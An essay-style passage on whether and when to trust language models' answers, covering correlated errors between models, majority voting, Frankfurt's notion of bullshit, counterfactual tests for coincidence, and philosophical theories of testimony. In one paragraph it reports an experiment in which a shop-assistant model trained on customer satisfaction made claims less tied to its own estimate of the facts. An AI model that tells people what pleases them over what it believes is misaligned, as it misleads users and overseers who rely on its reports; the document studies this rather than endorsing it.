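Asking a model the same question again under greedy decoding adds little evidence, as with the witness who only copies, because the answer hardly ever changes. If the decoder samples at random, agreement is more informative because it suggests that the model's probability is concentrated on one answer. In Kalai and colleagues' test of answering twice, Gemini 3 Pro's two answers agreed about 86% of the time when the first was right and 32% when it was wrong. A match therefore multiplied the odds that the answer was right by about 2.7. For Claude Opus 4.5,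 a match multiplied the odds by only about 1.4.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly helps catch errors that vary from one answer to the next, such as an invented birthday. It doesn't help if the training text contained the same mistake many times. A user who asked a thousand times could estimate the model's probabilities very accurately, but she would still have consulted only one source.

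Different companies' models also make overlapping errors, which limits the benefit of consulting several. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on large collections of test questions. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, especially if they shared characteristics such as a common base model. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. A user who compared their answers would have caught almost none of these shared errors.

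More accurate models also shared more of their errors, which is a problem for anyone using the best models to check one another. Some of this agreement might come from mistakes in the tests' answer keys, since two good models would both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. We would also expect models trained on much of the same text to share its misconceptions, but we can't tell from the agreement alone which explanation is correct.

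*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested whether voting helps. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This comparison may understate the usefulness of voting a little, because a user may not know in advance which model is best.

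The paper also emphasizes that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infers that the models collectively know the answers. That inference is weak, because if 15 people guessed at random on a question with four options, at least one of them would be right 98.7% of the time. A listener needs to be able to pick out the right answer, and a vote won't let her do that if most of the models make the same mistake.

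Models' errors may also overlap more than people's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. If these figures applied to the taxi witnesses, a second model that agreed with the first witness would raise the probability that the witness was right from 41% to only 45%, while a second person who agreed would raise it to between 58% and 67%.

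That difference probably overstates the true one, because the human figures come from other research and the correlation depends on the questions. Two forecasters who said "50%" to every yes-or-no question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had learned nothing from each other or from a common source. Some of the 0.77 may also come from events that surprised everybody. Researchers would have to give people and models the same questions to find out whether models' errors are more correlated than people's.

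A second source is a better check when it gets its information independently of the first. Someone can check a model's claim about a house sale against the land registry, just as a detective can compare a witness's account with footage from a street camera. Both checks work without settling how the model or the witness produced the statement.

### What "people err too" establishes

Pointing out that people make mistakes is a good reply only to someone who demands a source that never errs, since no witness or newspaper could meet that demand either. It doesn't show that a model's errors are as rare as a careful witness's, or as easy to catch. A witness may hesitate, and someone standing next to her may have seen something different, while several chatbots can give the same wrong answer with equal confidence. Models may still do better on some subjects. Finding out would require asking people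 and models the same questions and recording how often each is wrong, whether different witnesses or different models make the same errors, and how many of those errors a listener could have noticed.

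## Whether a truthful source must care about truth

Even if researchers made that comparison and found that a language model was wrong less often than a careful witness, some philosophers would still object to taking its word. They argue that the model is indifferent to truth, that it is right only by accident, or that a machine cannot testify at all. Lawyers have a related worry about purely statistical evidence.

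### Frankfurt's bullshitter

In *On Bullshit* (1986), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars from people who pay no attention to whether what they say is true. Sarah Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, but neither knows nor cares whether they do, as long as he seems sincere. He may be right. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt writes that bullshit need not be false, because what the speaker misrepresents is his "enterprise", or what he is up to. A good accuracy record therefore doesn't show that a source isn't bullshitting.

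Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued in 2024 that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. In their view, if it has none, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it has some, they come from its design, and its developers designed it to produce convincing text. Hicks and colleagues call its output "soft bullshit", meaning text produced with indifference to truth but no intention to mislead anyone about what the speaker is doing. They also suggest, less confidently, that because ChatGPT's function is to pass for a human speaker, it produces "hard bullshit", which does involve such an intention.

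They concede that true sentences may be more likely continuations than false ones, since people are right more often than chance. But human bullshitters also say many true things, partly because true statements are convincing, so a better-than-chance record doesn't show that a source cares about truth.

The first half of this argument would also apply to a rock, which has no intentions. Hicks and colleagues reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces sentences that look like claims, and that its designers made it good at this. But the loudspeaker at the railway station also produces such sentences without caring about anything. If its announcements don't count as soft bullshit, because engineers connected it to a sensor so that they would be right, then the engineers' aims matter, and rewarding a model for correct answers should count in its favour too. If the announcements do count, then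 passengers are right to rely on some soft bullshit, and the label gives them no reason to doubt what they hear.

The second half depends on what developers train for. "Convincing text" is a fair description of the goal when models are trained on human ratings, but a poor one when a program checks their sums. Hicks and colleagues also doubted that databases and search engines would help much, because they expected a model to use the results only to sound more convincing. GeneGPT, the model that queries genetics databases, scored highly, which counts against that prediction.

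In Liang and colleagues' experiment with the shop assistant, the model's claims depended less on its own estimate of the facts after it was trained on customer satisfaction. This dependence matters to a listener whether or not the model cares about anything. If the model were indifferent to truth simply because it has no attitudes, further training couldn't have made it more indifferent.

### Replies to the charge

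Fisher objects that a model without a mind can't be a speaker in Frankfurt's sense, just as nobody is asking for quiet when the wind in the trees makes a sound like "shhh". *When the Wrong AI Gets Called “Bullshit”* calls the charge of bullshit a category error, because Frankfurt's account presupposes someone who can know things. Fisher therefore proposes a substitute, "mindless bullshitting", which means answering a factual question without having assessed whether the answer is true. On this definition, a model that only predicts the next word is bullshitting, but one that checks its answer against outside sources is not.

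In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time the former British prime minister John Major fell in a pond. It described a garden party, a misstep and a good-natured smile. A month later, it replied that there was no record of such an incident. Fisher took this as a sign that ChatGPT had begun checking its answers, though further training to decline doubtful questions could have produced the same reply.

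Fisher doesn't require the check to work well. Under her definition, a model that compares every answer with a hoax website isn't bullshitting, but one that reliably names capitals from memory is. Most people who say that Paris is the capital of France don't stop to assess whether it's true either. If they aren't bullshitting because somebody checked the fact long ago, it is hard to see why the same check shouldn't count for a model trained on what that person wrote. Fisher leaves open whether her definition applies to people.

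David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan replied in 2025 that critics should judge a model's output, not its attitudes. Wyatt's *Output first* sets out their three reasons. First, models that developers have trained to be correct seem to track the truth, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading. Second, comparing a model to a human bullshitter suggests that the model could have cared about the truth. Third, Hicks and colleagues have to condemn every answer alike. Wyatt contrasts a ChatGPT list of five philosophy articles that don't exist with comments from Claude that identify real flaws in a draft, and only the list seems to deserve to be called bullshit.

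Wyatt proposes that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Florian Cova, a waiter in Nice describes sardines in oil as "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence". Wyatt adds that a source is bullshitting when it uses a process that produces bullshit more often than not. If wrong answers count as bullshit, whether a model is bullshitting depends on its error rate. Claude 4.5 Haiku was then bullshitting on the AA-Omniscience questions, since more than half of its definite answers were wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon, at 7%, was not.

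The drawback of Wyatt's account is that it also counts honest mistakes as bullshit. A witness who sincerely misremembers the colour of a car does nothing to further the inquiry, but few people would call her statement bullshit. Unlike Frankfurt's account, Wyatt's gives no way to distinguish her from the politician.

In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) argues that neither Fisher nor Gunkel and Coghlan fully answer Hicks and colleagues on their own terms. His reply draws on theories of function, including one that Larry Wright published in 1973. For Wright, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so the heart's function is to pump blood rather than to thump. Applied to chatbots, this theory would give different products different functions. If a developer keeps one version because it gives more right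 answers, giving right answers is part of that version's function. If the developer keeps another because customers enjoy it, it has the function of pleasing them.

### By-products and coincidences

Fisher also writes that a model's truths appear to be accidental by-products of how it works. But a by-product need not be a coincidence. People can learn a tree's age by counting its rings, because an older tree would have more, even though trees don't grow rings to record their age.

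A stopped clock is the standard example of a source that is right only by coincidence. Like the station loudspeaker that replayed yesterday's announcements, it fails the test because its output would have been the same if the facts had been different. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka, 2024) describes the opposite case, a clock that its owner always sets ten minutes fast. The clock is never right, but he can work out the time from it because its reading changes with the time.

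| Source | When it is right | If the fact had been different |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped clock | Twice a day | Same reading |
| Clock set ten minutes fast | Never | Different reading |
| Working thermometer | Nearly always, within its margin of error | Different reading |
| Model naming a well-known capital | Nearly always | Different answer, through what people wrote |
| Model inventing a stranger's birthday | About once in 365 times | Same answer |

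When a model answers from memory, a difference in the facts has to reach it through a chain of writers, like the one that passed down the date of the Battle of Waterloo. The connection between the facts and the answer fails if writers made the claim up, if the network stored it badly, or if the facts changed after the training text ended.

Suppose a model's training text ends in January, and in October a user asks who the mayor of her town is. The model names the woman who was mayor in January. If she won the election in May, the answer is true, but the model would have given it even if she had lost. The model is like the stopped clock in this respect, but its answer is still useful evidence because mayors often stay in office for years. A man who had been on a remote island since January would answer the same way.

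For arithmetic, the test has to be whether the source would also get similar sums right, because seven plus five couldn't have been anything but twelve. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out another complication in 1981. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well, but if he were ill, the family would tell her he was well to spare her the worry. She would believe the same thing either way, even though she can plainly see how he is. Nozick's solution was to keep the method fixed and ask what she would believe from looking at him if he were ill. Similarly, a model that reads a train's platform from live departures passes the test, even if it would have guessed the same platform without them.

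Some philosophers prefer to ask whether a belief could easily have been false, a condition they call safety. Nikolaj Pedersen argued at UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026) that many true beliefs based on AI fail this condition and so aren't knowledge. His evidence comes from image classifiers, which can misidentify a picture after changes to its pixels that no person would notice. How often this happens with text is less clear. A user can get some idea by phrasing a question several ways. If only a question phrased like an encyclopedia gets the answer that the Moon landing happened, she could easily have got a false answer.

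### The bus that nobody saw

One night, a bus forces a woman off the road and drives away. She can't tell which company it belonged to, but Blue Bus runs 80% of the buses in town. In another town, two companies run equal numbers of buses, and a witness to a similar accident says that the bus was blue. She is right about the colour 80% of the time, whichever colour it is. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the bus was blue are

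first town: 80/20 × 1 = 4

second town: 50/50 × 0.8/0.2 = 4

The probability is 80% in both cases. In a civil suit, where the woman needs to show only that her claim is more likely than not, most people would accept the witness's word as enough but not the company's share of the buses. The puzzle grew out of a Massachusetts case decided in 1945.

One explanation uses the test for coincidence. If the bus had been red, the witness would probably have said so, but Blue Bus would still have run 80% of the buses, so its market share multiplies the odds by 1. A second is that a witness's mistake would need explaining, perhaps by bad light, while meeting one of the other 20% of buses would not. A third reason is practical. If market share were enough, Blue Bus would pay for every accident in which nobody identified the bus, and the smaller company's drivers would have less reason to be careful.

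Being numerical doesn't disqualify evidence. Courts accept DNA matches, which experts report as probabilities, because the result depends on whose blood was at the scene.

When a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 because about 80% of its training text says so, the 80% is closer to a count of witnesses, some of whom copied from one another, than to Blue Bus's market share. Most of Blue Bus's fleet had nothing to do with the accident, whereas the texts are about the city in question. GPT-3's claim that John Prescott was born in Hull looks much more like reliance on market share. Prescott represented Hull in Parliament, and a model with no record of his birthplace could have named Hull wherever he was born.

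So one model can give both kinds of answer, and the user may see no difference between them. People do this too. A neighbour who saw nothing might say "It was a Blue bus" because most buses are Blue. Courts guard against this by requiring ordinary witnesses to speak from personal knowledge.

How much this matters depends on what the answer is for. Someone who left an umbrella on an unidentified bus can reasonably call Blue Bus first, but a judge deciding who must pay for an injury needs evidence about the particular bus.

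### Track records and default trust

Even if a model's answer depends on the facts, philosophers disagree about what entitles a listener to believe it. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume argued that the only reason to believe witnesses is experience that their reports usually match the facts. On this view, a model's use of statistics doesn't count against it. Models and people face the same test, and a model can pass it on some subjects and fail it on others.

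A familiar objection is that hardly anyone has personally checked enough reports. A woman who believes that doctors are usually right about measles learned this mostly from other people. Users who consult a benchmark likewise rely on the testers' word. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila 2025) develops a theory in which the support for a belief is spread across a group of people. This theory fits both cases better than Hume's picture of a solitary observer does.

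In 1764 Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, argued that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. If trust came from experience, he reasoned, children would be the most sceptical of all, but they believe almost anything and learn caution later. A listener may therefore believe a speaker unless she has a reason not to.

Reid's argument for trusting testimony by default doesn't extend easily to models, because it rests on a tendency to tell the truth that he attributed to human nature. A model learns from text written by people who have that tendency, but the text includes their novels, advertisements and lies. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus 2025) surveys the strategies people use to judge familiar sources and concludes that chatbots present a new challenge.

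Iizuka reports a more hopeful view from Adam Carter, who suggested that users can rely on ChatGPT because they filter what it tells them. Iizuka puts this into a simple formula. Let a be the share of the model's statements that are true, and b the chance that the user correctly recognises a true statement as true or a false one as false. If she believes only what passes her filter, the share of her beliefs that are true is

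ab / [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]

With a at 60% and b at 90%, this comes to 93%, so a mediocre source can give a discerning user mostly true beliefs. But the result depends heavily on b. If users were only as good at spotting a model's errors as people are at telling lies from truths, b would be 54% and the share 64%. Iizuka warns that nobody knows whether people's filters work on AI, especially if people unconsciously treat a chatbot as a person.

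Under Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, the listener does not need evidence about her source. In 1979 he proposed that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Iizuka notes that the philosopher Billy Wheeler has applied a theory of this kind to machines. On this approach, a statistical process is as good as any other with the same success rate.

Its main difficulty is deciding which process to measure. When a user asks Gemini 4 Carbon for the capital of Australia, the process could be described as consulting a chatbot, consulting that model without a search engine, or asking a chatbot about a well-known city. Each description picks out a process with a different error rate. The same problem arises with people, since "believing a stranger" and "believing an eyewitness who saw the thief in daylight" can describe the same act.

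### Giving one's word

In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), Richard Moran argues that all of this misses what is special about telling, which is that the speaker gives an assurance and takes responsibility for its truth. If a woman tells her neighbour that the bakery is shut and he finds it open, he can complain to her, but not if he only concluded it was shut because he saw her come home without bread.

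On Moran's view, a model can provide evidence, as the empty shopping bag does, but it can't give its word, because nobody can hold it to account. The same would be true of a machine that used no statistics and never made a mistake. An assurance also doesn't show that a speaker is reliable, since a careless friend can give one as sincerely as a careful friend.

A company can sometimes give the assurance instead. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable after the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares for bereaved travellers. A company seems to withhold that assurance if it warns under every answer that its chatbot can make mistakes. The Scientific American opinion article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues that treating the program as an agent may shift blame away from the people who made it or used it.

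Jennifer Lackey's example of a schoolteacher shows that a good source need not believe what she says. The teacher is a creationist, but she thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence supports, so she gives her pupils an accurate lesson on evolution. Lackey argues that because the teacher's statements are reliable, her pupils come to know that humans evolved, although she neither believes it nor knows it herself.

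If Lackey is right, a model's lack of beliefs doesn't by itself prevent it from being a source of knowledge. But Lackey's teacher understands the evidence and chooses to follow it, so she has attitudes that critics think a model lacks. Lackey also restricts testimony to persons, who have varied intentions and motives.

| Account | What a source needs | Why a model might fail | Why a person might fail |
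|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, as Hicks and colleagues apply him | Concern for truth | It has no such concern | She doesn't care whether she is right |
| Test for coincidence | Statements that depend on the facts | It invents details or is out of date | She guesses or repeats old news |
| Hume | A good record | Poor record on the subject | Poor record on the subject |
| Reid | A natural tendency to tell the truth | It has no human nature | The listener has reason to doubt her |
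| Goldman | A reliable process | Too many errors of that kind | Too many errors of that kind |
| Moran | Responsibility for what it says | Nobody can hold it to account | She is joking or acting |
| Lackey | Reliable statements by a person | It isn't a person | Her statements are unreliable |

None of these accounts rejects a source merely for using probabilities. Hume's and Goldman's would reject a model with a poor record of accuracy, while on Moran's and Lackey's a model's output doesn't count as testimony even if its record is perfect.

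### Whether a chatbot can testify

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces this exclusion to the assumptions that a testifier must have intentions, be open to criticism as a responsible agent, and be someone others can trust in the full sense that allows for betrayal. He reports that Elizabeth Fricker calls automatic station announcements "fake testimony". Yet Fricker also accepts that a passenger who learns the voice is automatic still has reason to believe it. The dispute is therefore partly about how to classify a source that people may be entitled to believe anyway.

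Freiman points out that a diary can count as testimony even though its author never meant anyone to read it, so an intention to inform others isn't always necessary. He proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for output that meets three conditions. It must state or imply something that can be true or false, an AI must have generated it without direct human involvement, and the listener must experience it much as she would a statement from a person. Responsibility for errors stays with the people and institutions behind the system, although Freiman admits it can be hard to divide among so many.

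His definition of knowledge through AI-testimony is too generous, because it requires only that these conditions hold and that the statement is true. If a chatbot invents 3 March as a stranger's birthday and happens to be right, its answer would meet every condition, but a user who believed it would be right only by luck. How human the chatbot sounds doesn't help rule out such cases, so the definition needs a further condition, such as reliability or dependence on the facts.

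Iizuka focuses on the listener rather than the source. He says a listener treats a source as a testifier when accepting its statement at face value, and as an instrument when drawing a different conclusion from it. He found that ChatGPT often translated the philosophical term "defeat" into Japanese with a word for losing a battle or a lawsuit. Once he knew this, he could substitute the right word, just as someone whose clock is ten minutes fast subtracts ten minutes. Iizuka thinks treating a person as an instrument can be disrespectful, but he sees no such problem with present chatbots. Users can also test a chatbot repeatedly and share what they learn about its habits.

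This describes well how experienced users work, but their approach helps only with errors that follow a pattern. A user can correct a recurring mistranslation, but she can't work out someone's real birthday from knowing that the model invents birthdays.

Other philosophers disagree about whether models have minds. At the UC Irvine conference, Peter Graham examined an argument by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that chatbots do have minds and perform full speech acts. Yunlong Cao argued there that a program's steps best explain its output, so there is no reason to attribute thoughts to it. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, describe models as agents that can pursue epistemic goals, but they focus on whether such systems are reliable and well calibrated. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a 2026 thesis, proposes analyzing AIs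 as if they were human testifiers, without claiming that they are.

At the same conference, Edward Mark suggested a way to avoid the disagreement, which is to treat a model's answer as an indirect report of what some human authority would say. A user is justified in believing the answer if the authority is an expert on the subject and did assert it, the model reliably reports such assertions, and the user has good reason to think so. This account covers an answer about the date of Waterloo, which passes on what historians wrote, and it rules out the lucky birthday, because no expert stated the date. It doesn't cover a correct answer to a sum that nobody has written down, because there is no human statement for the model to report.
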